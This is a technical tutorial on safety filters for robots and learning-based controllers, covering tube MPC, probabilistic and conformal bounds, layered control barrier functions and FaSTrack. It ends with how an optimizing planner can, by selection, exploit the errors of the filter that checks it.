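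The search may fail at the next step, because a region can be safe even if the filter can't form a new plan from it. The filter then follows the last backup path, which is still safe because feedback keeps the error in Ω. If the search keeps failing until the path runs out, the terminal controller takes over. If the nominal system can stay in the terminal region, as on the track, the search never fails after its first success. Control engineers call this property recursive feasibility.

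All of this depends on *W*. If *w* can actually reach 0.15, the move of 0.2 from 0.7 can take the robot to 1.05. That is more than 0.2 from every permitted nominal position, so the filter finds no new plan and follows the old one, which holds *z* at 0.8. If *w* stays at 0.15, the error grows to 0.3 and the robot reaches 1.1.

The filter can detect this failure by calculating *w* after each step as *x*⁺ − *x* − *u*. A value of 0.15 proves that the bound of 0.1 was wrong, but by then the robot is past the limit. A tube gives no protection against the hidden variable of Mootz and colleagues, because that variable never affects anything the filter predicts.

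### Why a worst-case bound holds for any planner

The tube argument holds however the planner chooses its proposals, because it requires only that *w* stay in *W*, and *W* covers every state and action within the limits. *Parallel Explicit Tube Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) defines a tube as a sequence of sets that the state cannot leave "regardless of the disturbance sequence". A planner with a perfect model of the track could search for proposals that make *w* as harmful as possible. The worst it could do is keep *w* at 0.1 on every step, and a half-width of 0.2 already allows for that.

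An average-case bound can give a narrower tube. Suppose a designer records *w* over many runs and finds it spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, with each value independent of the last. The standard deviation of *w* is then 0.1/√3, or about 0.058. Each step keeps half of the previous error and adds a new *w*, so the error's standard deviation is 0.058/√(1 − 0.5²), or about 0.067. The error exceeds two standard deviations, or 0.13, only about 3 percent of the time. With a half-width of 0.13, the nominal path could go up to 0.87 instead of 0.8.

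Suppose *w* comes from wind. The values of *w* looked evenly spread because the recorded runs covered the whole track, but near one end the wind always blows outward at full strength. The old planner seldom stopped there. A new planner has some reason to wait at that end, so *w* is 0.1 at every step. The error passes 0.13 on the second step and climbs toward 0.2, and a robot whose nominal position is 0.87 ends up at 1.07. This can happen even if the planner has no information about the wind. The bound accurately summarized the old runs, but the new planner produces different ones.

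Independence also matters over long periods. If a bound has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing at each step, and the steps are independent, it fails at least once in 63 percent of thousand-step runs. If the noise has no upper limit, as with a normal distribution, no bound can hold forever. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters* (Curi, Lederer and colleagues, 2022) points out that such noise will eventually push even a very simple system out of any bounded safe set. The paper therefore guarantees safety only for a fixed number of steps.

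### Probability over models

A probabilistic guarantee can still hold for every planner, depending on what the probability refers to. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, extend their filter to nonlinear systems with unknown parameters. A statistical model fitted to data gives a probability distribution over the parameters, and the filter plans with their average. The filter is meant to keep the state and action within their limits at all times with at least a chosen probability *p*.

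The nominal path in this version starts at the current state, so the tube starts with zero width and grows. The filter shrinks the limits on the *i*-th step of the plan by a fraction

ε*ᵢ* = ε(1 − √ρ*ⁱ*)/(1 − √ρ)

The constant ε is the allowance for one step of model error. The constant ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how slowly feedback brings the real state back to the planned one. On the track, feedback halves the error at each step, so √ρ is 0.5. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives 0.1, 0.15 and 0.175, as in the table.

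Wabersich and Zeilinger's main result, Theorem 4.6, is that for any positive ε, the tightening can compensate for model error up to some size. If the filter admits only errors within that size and finds a backup path at the start, the system stays safe with probability *p*. The theorem doesn't specify the size, so they suggest finding it by simulation, drawing random starting states and parameters and reducing the permitted error until every simulated run stays within the tightened limits.

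The filter also needs a map from each state and action to the set of errors that could occur there. With probability at least *p*, these sets must contain the real error at every time step, for every state and action. In the main example, the uncertainty is whether the real parameters lie inside a region that the data make likely. If they do, the error bound holds for all planners, but if they don't, some planner may be able to exceed it at every step.

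Because the bound varies with state and action, the filter does not have to assume the worst error found anywhere. It plans backup paths only through places where the bound is small enough. Data from one planner can therefore support a filter for another, since the parameters are the same for both. Where the old data provide little information about those parameters, the bound is large and the filter avoids the area. Curi and colleagues make a similar assumption. Their model gives a prediction and an uncertainty for each state and action, and they assume that, with high probability, the real system is within a fixed multiple of that uncertainty from the prediction for all states and actions at once.

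All of this requires the equations to have the right form. Wabersich and Zeilinger tested their filter on a simulated pendulum that had to learn to swing up to 180 degrees without passing 185. The model used powers of the angle up to the fifth, which can only approximate the sine function in the pendulum's equation of motion, and it started with a little data from near the hanging position. After eight attempts of 70 steps each, the pendulum reached the top without breaking a limit, and the filter intervened less as the model improved. Without the filter, the same learning method broke the limits. One successful learning run can't test a probability level, but it shows that the filter can let a learner move gradually into states it has no data on.

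*Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2019) also replaces the worst-case tube, using probabilistic reachable sets that contain the error with a chosen probability instead of always.

### Probability over runs

Conformal prediction needs much weaker assumptions about the system. A designer runs the system *n* times, records the largest model error in each run, and ranks these errors. With 99 runs, there is at least a 90 percent probability that the largest error in a new run will be no greater than the 90th smallest recorded value. The system's equations can take any form, but the new run must come from the same source as the recorded ones, so the same policy must choose the actions.

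Using the bound in the filter violates this condition, because it changes how the filter acts. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem as circular. The margin determines the controller, the controller determines the runs, and the runs determine the error from which the designer calculates the margin.

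They construct an example in which this defeats a barrier-function filter. The state *x* must not fall below zero. The filter's model assumes that d*x*/d*t* = *u*, where *u* is the action, but the real state moves the opposite way, with d*x*/d*t* = −(1 + *x*)*u*. The designer collects data with a policy that always applies a small negative action, which makes the real state rise, so every recorded run is safe. With an action of −0.1, one-second runs and starting positions spread evenly between 0 and 1, the model error stays below 0.31 in 90 percent of runs.

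The filter uses a margin of 0.31 and enforces *u* ≥ 0.31 − γ*x*, where γ is the positive constant in its barrier condition. Near zero it therefore requires a positive action. In the filter's model this action moves the state away from danger, but in reality it pushes the state down through zero. At zero the model error is at least 0.62, twice the bound. The filter forces the dangerous action whatever the planner proposes, so the planner plays no part in this failure.

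The same thing can happen in less extreme cases, when the model has the sign of the response right but its size wrong. Suppose the robot on the track moves 1.2 times as far as it intends, so that *w* = 0.2*u*. A planner that never moves the robot more than 0.1 per step produces errors of at most 0.02, and a filter based on that planner's records uses a tube of half-width 0.04. With the robot at 0.6, a bolder planner then proposes a move of 0.38. The filter predicts 0.98, adds 0.02 for the error and accepts, but the robot arrives at 1.056. The worst-case error over all permitted actions, which go up to 0.5, is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. A filter using that bound would have allowed a move of only 0.3, which takes the robot to 0.96.

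Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues propose changing the policy gradually. They collect new data after each change and, before the next one, enlarge the margin by the largest increase in error it could cause. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) does the same for a robot among other agents that react to it. The next safety distance is the one measured under the current policy plus an allowance for how differently the other agents may behave under the new one. Both methods keep the guarantee from one policy to the next. But the designer has to supply a bound on how much a change of policy can alter the errors or the other agents' behavior, and calibration data from a single policy cannot establish that bound.

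Another way to use data is to learn the set *W* itself. *Learning-based Rigid Tube Model Predictive Control* (2023) starts with a large set known to contain every disturbance, then fits the smallest version of it that covers all the disturbances seen. For two state variables, its theorem requires about 1,155 samples to conclude, with 99.5 percent confidence, that at most 1 percent of disturbances fall outside the learned set. The method was tested in simulations of one car following another, with 300 runs for each sample size, starting near the edge of what the controller could handle. The system stayed within its limits in 84 percent of runs when the set was learned from 10 samples, and in all runs when it was learned from 100 or more.

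The theorem assumes that disturbances are independent and drawn from the same distribution. In the car example, the disturbance includes the acceleration of the car in front, which the simulation drew at random. A real driver who brakes hard keeps braking for several steps, and may also respond to being followed too closely. Either behavior breaks the assumption, so 1,155 samples would no longer support the conclusion. The large initial set would still be valid, since it contains everything the other driver can do.

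### When the form of the system is known

Records from a cautious planner are more useful if the designer knows that the system is linear. For the robot that moves 1.2 times as far as intended, the designer could estimate the factor of 1.2 from small moves and apply it to large ones. The accuracy depends on the measurement noise. If each measured move is off by at most 0.01, a move of 0.1 determines the factor to within 0.1, which leaves an uncertainty of 0.05 in a move of 0.5. A recorded move of 0.5 would have reduced that uncertainty to 0.01.

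Wang and Angeli (2026), in *Tube-Based Robust Data-Driven Predictive Control for Linear Time-Invariant Systems*, turn this idea into a complete method. Their controller takes weighted averages of recorded stretches of motion, without estimating *A* and *B* for its predictions. The weights are positive and add to one, so the noise in the average is never larger than the noise in a single measurement. The records are valid for any later controller if the recorded actions were varied enough to bring out everything the system can do and the designer knows a hard limit on the sensor noise. The method does not yet allow for disturbances to the motion itself, such as wind. Restricting predictions to weighted averages also rules out some plans the real system could carry out.

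If the robot's wheels slip during large moves, the system is not linear, and the slipping would not appear in records of small moves. The designer would need either records of large moves or a separate bound on the effect of slipping.

### Tubes around neural networks

For complicated robots, engineers often have no equations whose form they trust, so they use neural networks instead. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) builds a tube around the predictions of several networks trained on the same data. Each network predicts the next state and how much random noise to expect. Where the networks' predictions differ, the data are probably too sparse for an accurate prediction.

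The filter measures its certainty as the noise variance divided by the sum of the noise variance and the variance between networks. The certainty is 0.5 when the two variances are equal, and about 0.91 when the variance between networks is a tenth of the noise variance. The filter accepts only plans on which the certainty stays above a threshold throughout the tube. Without this condition, the search for a backup path could settle on a place where the networks wrongly predict safety.

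Inside the certain region, the tube is an ellipsoid, or stretched ball, at each step. The filter carries the ellipsoid forward using a linear approximation of the networks, then enlarges it to allow for new noise and the approximation's error. Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that the tube contains every state the real system can reach if three assumptions hold. Within the certain region, the networks must have negligible average error and must not underestimate the noise. The system must also be smooth, with known limits on how quickly its behavior changes. They tested the tube on a simulated cart with a pole, taking these limits as known, and all 100,000 runs stayed inside it.

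This design relies on disagreement between networks to show whether old data justify the bound for a new planner. If the new planner proposes something unfamiliar, the networks' predictions should differ and the filter should reject the proposal. But networks trained on the same data can share an error and make the same wrong prediction. The planner also learns from these networks, so a shared error would carry over to both the planner and the filter.

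The version that Frauenknecht and colleagues tested in training has no formal guarantee. It uses a simpler calculation of the tube, applies no feedback on the error, checks certainty only along the nominal path, and treats the limits as soft. It still broke the limits less often than an earlier filter that used similar networks without a certainty condition, in tests on a pendulum, the cart and pole, and a drone with 12 state variables, over eight training runs each. The difference was larger for the cart and the drone than for the pendulum. The researchers suggest that the earlier filter's planner exploits model errors more easily when there are more dimensions. Planners trained with the new filter performed their tasks about as well as those trained without one.

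### When the filter cannot measure the state exactly

So far we have assumed that the filter receives the exact state. With imperfect sensors, the feedback also responds to measurement error and adds some of it to the robot's motion. If the position reading on the track is off by up to 0.05, the feedback adds up to 0.025 of error per step. The tube's half-width rises from 0.2 to (0.1 + 0.025)/0.5 = 0.25, and the limit for the nominal path drops to 0.75.

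Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig (2022), in *Robust Predictive Output-Feedback Safety Filter for Uncertain Nonlinear Control Systems*, handle sensors that measure only part of the state. They use an observer, an algorithm that estimates the full state from past readings and actions, with a bound on its error. At each step, the new bound is the old one times a factor below one, plus a term for new disturbances. The filter uses this bound to widen its tube. The bound assumes a known limit on disturbances and a property of the observer that holds for every permitted action, so it holds for any planner.

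In a simulation, a mass on a spring had to stay within 0.85 of the center. A sensor measured its position but not its speed. The mass started at 0.79, moving outward. Without the filter it left the allowed range at once, and with the filter it stayed inside for all 60 steps. The filter had the correct disturbance limit in this test, so the result does not show how it would perform with a wrong one.

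The method still requires the system to be detectable from its sensors. Here the observer can estimate the speed of the mass from changes in its position.

The same approach works for other kinds of filter. *Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) replaces the safety of the estimated state with the lowest safety of any state within the error bound. If safety on the track is 1 − |*x*|, an estimate of *x* = 0.8 with an error of up to 0.05 gives a safety of 0.15 instead of 0.2. For a robot avoiding obstacles, this means treating each obstacle as larger than it is. The paper gets its error bound from conformal prediction, so the calibration runs must still be representative once the filter is in use.

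*Output Feedback MPC with Adaptive Tubes* (2026) estimates the system's parameters along with its state. It treats the resulting mismatch between the estimator and the prediction model as one more disturbance. Because it keeps the parameter estimates fixed during each plan, the bound on this disturbance does not grow with the length of the plan.

### Lost room and missing solutions

On the track, tightening cuts both the nominal path's range and the planned action by 20 percent. Wang and colleagues use a standard two-variable test system that shows a larger loss of available action. If its variables are a position and a speed, the speed must not exceed 2, the action must not exceed 1, and *w* can change either variable by up to 0.1 per step. With their feedback, the tube lowers the nominal path's speed limit to about 1.75 and the limit on planned actions to about 0.72. This reserves more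 than a quarter of the available action for corrections, even though *w* is at most a tenth of the action limit.

The loss grows when feedback reduces errors slowly. For the pendulum, Wabersich and Zeilinger used ρ = 0.99 and a one-step allowance of 2 percent. By the end of a 20-step plan, the tightening reaches 38 percent. At 58 steps, the same formula would leave no permitted region. A longer plan normally gives the filter more ways to reach safety, but a growing tube also makes the limits at the end of the plan stricter.

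If the error bound is too large, the filter's problem has no solution. On the track, a bound of 0.5 on *w* requires a tube of half-width 1, which leaves only a single point for the nominal path, and the corrections use up all the available action. With any larger bound, the filter cannot find a plan from any position. *Learning-based Rigid Tube Model Predictive Control* warns that a cautious disturbance set can leave a controller with very few usable starting states, or none. Failing to find a plan is more serious at the start of a run than in the middle, because the filter has no earlier backup path to follow.

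Designers can respond by learning more about the system while it runs. *Adaptive Model Predictive Safety Certification for Learning-based Control* (2021) describes a filter that keeps a set of possible parameter values and updates it from measurements. As the set shrinks, the tube can shrink too, so the filter can accept proposals that it had to refuse earlier. The worst-case guarantee still holds, provided that the real parameters never leave the set.

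Frauenknecht and colleagues use soft constraints for cases where their filter finds no solution. A soft constraint lets a plan exceed a limit but adds a penalty to the optimization when it does. The filter can then return an action even when no plan meets every limit, but that action is no longer proven to keep the system safe.

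## Theory: carrying a guarantee from a simplified model to the full robot

A tube allows for any error up to a stated size. For many robots, the designer also knows where the error comes from and how fast it fades. The filter models the robot as a point that moves at the commanded velocity, but the real robot, with its legs, wheels or rotors, takes time to change speed. A low-level controller, the tracker, removes the difference between the commanded and actual velocities. If it works fast enough, a guarantee for the point also holds for the robot.

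Engineers have long split control into layers that run at different speeds. *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (Matni, Ames and Doyle, 2024) describes a slow layer that decides where to go, a faster one that plans a path and a very fast one that tracks it. The Apollo missions divided guidance from control in a similar way. In the designs below, the filter sits between the planner and the tracker and corrects the planner's velocity command before the tracker receives it.

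### Two models and a projection

*Learning for Layered Safety-Critical Control with Predictive Control Barrier Functions* (Compton, Cohen and Ames, 2024) calls the filter's model the reduced-order model. Its state *z* may be just the robot's position, with d*z*/d*t* = *v*, where *v* is the commanded velocity. The full-order model describes the whole robot. Its state *x* also includes velocities, tilt and the speeds of internal parts, and its actions are motor torques. A projection Π extracts *z* from *x*, and another map extracts the robot's actual velocity.

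The guarantee carries over only if safety depends on *z* alone. Collision avoidance meets this requirement because it depends only on position. Staying upright depends on more than *z*, so a legged robot can topple while braking for an obstacle without breaking the filter's constraint. The real *z* must also move exactly as the reduced-order model predicts for the robot's actual velocity, as position always does. The only model error is then the tracking error, the difference between the actual and commanded velocities.

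A tracking function *V(x)* measures this error as a nonnegative number. *V* is scaled so that the error can make the true safety *h* fall at most *V* per second faster than the filter predicts. The tracker must shrink *V* at a rate of at least λ, so that d*V*/d*t* ≤ −λ*V*.

### The rate condition

The filter chooses a command for which *h* should change at a rate of at least −α*h*. With the tracking error included, the real rate satisfies

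d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h* − *V*

At the limit, where *h* is zero, this still allows *h* to fall if *V* is positive. So *h* is not a valid barrier function for the full robot. The remedy is to combine *h* and *V* in a composite barrier:

*H* = (λ − α)*h* − *V*

Its rate of change is (λ − α) times that of *h*, minus that of *V*. Inserting the two bounds gives

d*H*/d*t* ≥ (λ − α)(−α*h* − *V*) + λ*V* = −α(λ − α)*h* + α*V* = −α*H*

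If *H* starts non-negative, it therefore stays non-negative. When λ is greater than α, this implies that *h* is at least *V*/(λ − α), which is never negative, so the robot is safe. Tamas Molnar and colleagues published this theorem in 2022, and Compton and colleagues restate and prove it. The theorem requires that the tracking error decay faster than the filter lets the robot approach danger, and that the robot start with *H* ≥ 0.

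*Safety of Layered Control Systems via Control Barrier Morphisms* (Ames, Moeller and colleagues, 2026) shows why *H* has this form. If *h* and *V* changed exactly at their worst permitted rates, *H* ≥ 0 would describe the largest set of starting values from which *h* never became negative. A designer who knows only these worst-case rates can't guarantee safety from any larger set.

### A robot in front of a wall

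Suppose a robot is 1 m from a wall and *h* is its distance from the wall. The filter has α = 1 per second, so at 1 m it allows an approach at 1 m/s. But the robot arrives at 3 m/s, and the planner keeps proposing full speed ahead. The filter cuts the command to the limit, which leaves a tracking error of 2 m/s. If the tracker removes this error at exactly the rate λ, the distance follows

d*h*/d*t* = −*h* − 2·e^(−λ*t*)

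With λ = 5, the solution is *h* = 0.5·e^(−*t*) + 0.5·e^(−5*t*), which is always positive. With λ = 2, it is *h* = 2·e^(−2*t*) − e^(−*t*). This reaches zero when e^(−*t*) = 1/2, so the robot hits the wall after 0.69 seconds. The rate condition holds in both cases, since 5 and 2 are both greater than 1. The slower tracker fails the starting condition, because *H* starts at (2 − 1) × 1 − 2 = −1.

| Tracking rate λ (per second) | Largest starting error with a guarantee | What happens with an error of 2 m/s |
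|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 m/s | Never reaches the wall |
| 3 | 2 m/s | Never reaches the wall |
| 2 | 1 m/s | Hits after 0.69 s at 0.5 m/s |
| 1 | None | Hits after 0.50 s at 1.2 m/s |
| 0.5 | None | Hits after 0.45 s at 1.6 m/s |

Making the filter more cautious by lowering α doesn't protect a robot that is already moving too fast for its distance from the wall. At speed *s*, the tracking error is *s* − α*h*, so *H* = (λ − α)*h* − (*s* − α*h*) = λ*h* − *s*, and α drops out. The robot's speed can be at most λ times its distance from the wall, whatever α is. A lower α helps only by slowing the robot earlier.

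The example also assumes that the error shrinks at rate λ even while the command is changing. A basic tracker, which accelerates the robot at *k* times the tracking error, doesn't satisfy this assumption. With *k* = 3 and α = 1, a robot that starts 1 m from the wall at the permitted 1 m/s has no tracking error at first. As the robot gets closer, the command drops, the robot's speed lags behind the command, and the robot touches the wall after 2.4 seconds at just under 3 cm/s. To prevent this, *k* must be at least 4α. With *k* = 5, a robot whose speed starts at no more than 3.6 times its distance stays within that ratio and never reaches the wall. This holds for any planner, provided the filter limits the approach to this wall from the start.

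A filter might not do so. In their simulations, Compton and colleagues use the distance to the nearest obstacle as the barrier function. Suppose such a filter guides a robot down a corridor, 1 m from the side wall, toward a wall at the end. The side wall is the nearest obstacle until the robot is 1 m from the end wall, so the filter doesn't limit forward speed until then. A robot moving at 3 m/s then suddenly has a tracking error of 2 m/s, and with λ = 2 it crashes. The route is safe for the point in the filter's model, which can stop instantly. A planner that knows of the lag can use it to choose where the robot arrives with a large tracking error, or to slow down in time. A filter with a separate limit for each wall would start slowing the robot 3 m from the end.

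### When the error does not fall steadily

A tracking error may grow before it shrinks, for example when a drone has to tilt before it can brake. *Safety-Critical Control via Recurrent Tracking Functions* (Liu and Mallada, 2025) therefore drops the requirement that *V* fall at every moment. Instead, from any starting time, *V* has to fall below its starting value times e^(−β*t*) at some point within a fixed window, where *t* is the time elapsed since the start. Between such points it may rise.

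This makes *V* easier to find, because the designer doesn't have to construct a special function that always decreases. Suppose the tracking error never exceeds *M* times its starting size times e^(−β*t*). Then the size of the error is itself a recurrent tracking function, with a rate slightly below β, if the window is long enough. But the permitted starting error is smaller. When *h* is a distance, it is (β − α)*h*/*M*. For the robot at the wall, with β = 5, an error of 2 m/s is acceptable only if *M* is at most 2.

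Liu and Mallada simulated a point mass moving past two round obstacles, with β = 2.45 and *M* = 3.24. At a distance of 1 from an obstacle, the formula permits a starting error of 0.60 with α = 0.5 and 0.45 with α = 1. The run with α = 0.5 was safe. The run with α = 1 started outside the permitted set, the run with α = 5 failed the rate condition, and both entered an obstacle. The theorem gives only a sufficient condition, so other starts outside the set could still be safe.

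They calculated β and *M* for periods when the filter was not intervening. While it intervenes, its changing command acts as a disturbance to the tracker. Their result for disturbances is weaker because it only bounds how far the robot can pass the limit.

### Predictive barrier functions

Some tracking error never goes away. Compton and colleagues allow for this by assuming only that d*V*/d*t* ≤ −λ*V* + μ, so *V* may settle as high as μ/λ. The filter then requires the predicted rate of change of *h* to be at least −α*h* + δ, where δ is extra caution. If λ is greater than α, a constant δ of μ/λ is enough. For the robot at the wall, a lasting error of up to 0.1 m/s requires δ = 0.1, and the filter's command reaches zero 10 cm from the wall. The earlier margin *L*γ/α is also 10 cm for a model error of that size.

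For a complicated robot, λ and μ are hard to find, and a constant δ makes the filter more cautious than necessary most of the time. Compton and colleagues therefore calculate δ for each state by simulating the full robot. They start with δ = 0, simulate the robot and its filter for some time ahead, and find the worst violation of the barrier condition. They raise δ in proportion to that violation and repeat. They call a barrier function with this correction a predictive barrier function.

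The simulations take too long to repeat fully at every step, so the method also trains a neural network to estimate δ. The training penalizes underestimates more than overestimates, because only underestimates can cause danger. It caps δ at 5 in states where no δ keeps the robot safe.

They tested both versions on simulated obstacle avoidance in two dimensions, with a tracker slower than the rate condition requires (λ < α). The ordinary filter broke the safety constraint, while the filters with calculated and learned δ kept the robot safe. This is consistent with the theorem, which doesn't guarantee safety when λ is below α but doesn't rule it out.

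The hardware test repeated this comparison on ARCHER, a one-legged robot that hops on a spring and steers with three flywheels. Its full-order model has 16 state variables, while the filter treats it as a point moving in a plane. The robot violated the constraint several times while crossing a cluttered area with the ordinary filter, but stayed safe throughout with both predictive versions. The calculated version ran at only about 5 updates a second, even though it improved δ just once per update. The learned version ran at 100 updates a second, fast enough to follow each hop. Its δ rose in flight, when the robot cannot change its velocity, and fell sharply when the foot touched the ground.

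ARCHER tracks commands worse than its simulator predicts, mainly because the position of its center of mass is uncertain, so Compton and colleagues varied that position randomly in training. The guarantee assumes that δ is exact, which neither the network nor a few rounds of simulation can ensure. The simulations also need a rule for what the planner will propose next, and Compton and colleagues used one that heads for the goal at limited speed. Like a margin measured under one planner, the resulting δ may be too small for another.

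### Transferring a barrier to a different system

In *On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems*, Bousias, Stamouli and colleagues (2026) allow any two systems linked by a simulation function, so the reduced-order model need not be a projection that is exact apart from tracking error. The simulation function bounds the difference between the systems' outputs and decays when a suitable controller makes one system follow the other. For each state of the real robot, the researchers find the closest state of the simple model, evaluate the simple model's barrier function there, and subtract a margin φ(*V*), where *V* is now the value of the simulation function.

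The margin must grow fast enough with *V* to satisfy

φ′(*V*)·*a*(*V*) ≥ *b*(φ(*V*)) + *r*(*V*)

Here φ′ is the slope of φ, and *a* is how fast the simulation function decays. The function *b* limits how fast the simple model's barrier function may fall, and *r* bounds the remaining mismatch between the two systems. With *a* = λ*V*, *b* = αφ and *r* = *V*, the smallest margin proportional to *V* is *V*/(λ − α). The transferred barrier is *h* − *V*/(λ − α), which is the composite barrier divided by λ − α. For the robot at the wall with λ = 5, the margin starts at 0.5 m and shrinks as the error decays.

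Bousias and colleagues apply the method to a quadrotor in a cluttered space, using a barrier function designed for a point that accelerates on command. Their filter solves for the quadrotor's own actions, so it needs the full equations of motion while it runs. The simple model makes the barrier easier to design, but the filter's own model is no longer crude.

Ames and colleagues generalize in another direction, using category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies systems through the maps between them. A control barrier morphism is a map from a system to a simpler comparison system, such as a single number that decays at rate α. The real system must always do at least as well as the comparison. Suppose the whole layered system has one such map for the barrier and another for the tracking error. The two combine into one if they agree on what they share and if every state has an action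 that satisfies both conditions. For one filter and one tracker, this construction reproduces the composite barrier. Ames and colleagues expect it to extend to longer chains, such as a planner, a path generator and a tracker, but they have not proved this.

### Actuator lag, delay and large structures

Sometimes the filter's model of the robot is good but leaves out the actuators, and then even a short delay in them can make the filter unsafe. If a point robot obeys each command τ seconds late, its distance from the wall follows d*h*/d*t* = −α*h*(*t* − τ). When ατ is greater than 1/e, or about 0.37, *h* oscillates through zero, so the robot hits the wall. With α = 1 the longest safe delay is 0.37 seconds, and with α = 5 it is 0.07 seconds.

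Seiler, Jankovic and Hellstrom (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions With Unmodeled Dynamics Using Integral Quadratic Constraints*, handle delays and lags that the designer can bound but not measure. They write the action that reaches the robot as *u* + *w*, where *u* is the command and *w* is everything the actuator changes. A delay gives *w(t)* = *u*(*t* − τ) − *u(t)*. An integral quadratic constraint doesn't limit *w* at any one moment. It limits the accumulated size of *w*² by that of a signal *z*², which the filter calculates from its own past commands:

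∫ e^(α*t*)(*z*² − *w*²) d*t* ≥ 0, from time zero to any later time

The filter adds a multiple of *z*² − *w*² to its barrier condition and enforces the result for every possible *w*. A large *w* may push the robot toward danger now, but because the total is limited, it leaves less for later. Multiplying the condition by e^(α*t*) and integrating shows that *h* never becomes negative. The constraint covers every sequence of commands, so the proof doesn't depend on the planner.

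In their simulation, a point mass had to pass a round obstacle, with α = 5. A delay of 0.13 seconds made the ordinary filter's commands oscillate, and the path cut slightly into the obstacle. The robust filter took a wider path and oscillated less, but its optimization problem may have no solution, even when the actuators have unlimited power. Settings that make a solution more likely also push the path farther from the obstacle.

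The full model of a large flexible structure may have too many states to simulate in real time. In *Robust reduced-order model predictive control using peak-to-peak analysis of filtered signals*, Köhler, Scholz and Zeilinger (2025) simulate a small model along with a number that bounds its error. This number grows with the size of the motion and the actions, and decays when they are small, so a gentle plan can pass closer to the limits than a fixed bound such as *W* would allow.

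Small models usually keep the slow motions and drop the fast ones, so rapid changes in the actions cause most of the error. Weighting the signals by frequency accounts for this. On a chain of masses, springs and dampers with 100 state variables, the resulting bound was more than 10,000 times less conservative than existing ones. The method assumes a stable linear system, an exactly known full model and starting state, and a limit on outside disturbances. The engineer therefore needs the full model to design the controller, even though the controller never simulates it.

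### When the planner has the simpler model

FaSTrack, short for Fast and Safe Tracking, reverses the mismatch. The planner uses a simple model to replan quickly, and the tracker uses a fuller one. *FaSTrack* (Herbert, Chen and colleagues, 2017) combined a path planned in three dimensions with a quadrotor model with ten state variables. *FaSTrack* (Chen, Herbert and colleagues, 2021) extended the method and proved its guarantees. In one of its examples, the planner's car moves at constant speed and can change its turn rate instantly. The tracker's car has two more state variables because it must build up its speed and turn rate, and it is subject to disturbances.

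Before the robot runs, a computer solves a pursuit game between the two models. The tracker acts to reduce the distance between them, while the planning model and disturbances act to increase it. The solution gives the largest possible distance, and a controller that keeps the robot within it. During operation, the planner enlarges every obstacle by this maximum. The tracker may use any controller while the distance is small, but must use the one from the game when the distance reaches the maximum.

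A one-dimensional case shows where the bound comes from. Suppose the planned point can move at speed *v* in either direction and reverse instantly, while the robot can accelerate at most at *a*. If the point reverses while the robot is moving with it at full speed, their relative speed is 2*v*. By the time the robot matches the point's new velocity, their relative position has changed by (2*v*)²/(2*a*) = 2*v*²/*a*. If the robot lags behind the point beforehand, it can split this change between the two sides of the point, so the bound is about *v*²/*a*. With *v* = 1 m/s and *a* = 2 m/s², the bound is about half a meter.

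The bound assumes that the planner is trying to escape its own robot. Real planners don't do this, as Chen and colleagues point out, but the assumption makes the bound, like a tube, hold for any path that keeps to the planning model's speeds and turn rates, whichever planner produces it. The tracker's model and the limit on disturbances must also be right.

If the tracker cannot keep up indefinitely, the method of Chen and colleagues gives a bound that grows with time instead of a fixed one. Solving the game exactly is practical only for systems with up to about five state variables, or for larger ones with a special structure. *Robust Tracking with Model Mismatch for Fast and Safe Planning* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2018) replaces the exact solution with sum-of-squares optimization. This method searches for a region around the planned point where the tracker can always push the error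 inward at the boundary. It proves this by writing certain polynomials as sums of squares, which can never be negative. Some non-negative polynomials cannot be written this way, so the search may miss the smallest valid region. The bound is looser, but the method could handle a system with eight state variables that the exact method could not.

In the one-dimensional case, a fixed bound also makes the planner keep half a meter from every wall even when the robot moves slowly, whereas the margin *V*/(λ − α) falls to zero once the robot is moving as commanded.

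## Theory: how a planner's search finds the filter's errors

Tubes and worst-case margins hold for any planner, but many filters have no such bounds. Their designers know only how often the filter was right in tests, and that rate depends on which actions the test planner proposed.

A planner can find the filter's errors by chance, by selection or by intent. It finds them by chance if its proposals are unrelated to where the errors lie. Selection can occur because most planners compare many candidate actions and propose the one with the highest predicted reward. If the dangerous actions that the filter accepts also tend to have high predicted rewards, the planner will keep proposing them, even if it has no model of the filter. A planner finds errors by intent only if it has some model of the filter and picks an action because the filter will misjudge it. Selection requires no such model,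 so it can occur in very simple systems.

### How search multiplies an error rate

Suppose 1 percent of the actions a filter accepts are dangerous, and these also have the highest predicted rewards. A proposer that picks an accepted action at random picks a dangerous one 1 percent of the time. With the same filter, a planner that draws *n* accepted candidates independently and chooses the one with the highest predicted reward picks a dangerous action whenever the sample contains at least one. This happens with probability 1 − 0.99^*n*, which is 63 percent for 100 candidates and 99 percent for 500.

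The random proposer's risk also adds up over time. Over 100 decisions, it has a 63 percent chance of taking at least one dangerous action. But on average it takes only one, while the planner with 100 candidates takes 63.

The effect of selection depends on how the dangerous actions rank. The table gives the probability that the planner picks a dangerous action when 1 percent of the actions the filter accepts are dangerous.

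| Candidates compared | Dangerous actions all in the bottom half of scores | Danger unrelated to score | Dangerous actions spread over the top tenth | Dangerous actions score highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 1% | 6.5% | 9.6% |
| 100 | Practically 0 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 500 | Practically 0 | 1% | 10% | 99% |

Selection does no harm when reward is unrelated to the filter's errors. For example, a filter may misjudge a pan's temperature in a task that gives the same reward for hot and cold pans. If the actions the filter wrongly accepts earn low reward, search protects the system, because the planner almost never chooses them.

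But reward often increases as the planner approaches the limit that the filter enforces. On the wet road, the car's filter intervenes 17 m too late. A planner that minimizes travel time brakes as late as the filter allows, so it also brakes 17 m too late. A planner rewarded for a smooth ride might brake early enough to avoid the error.

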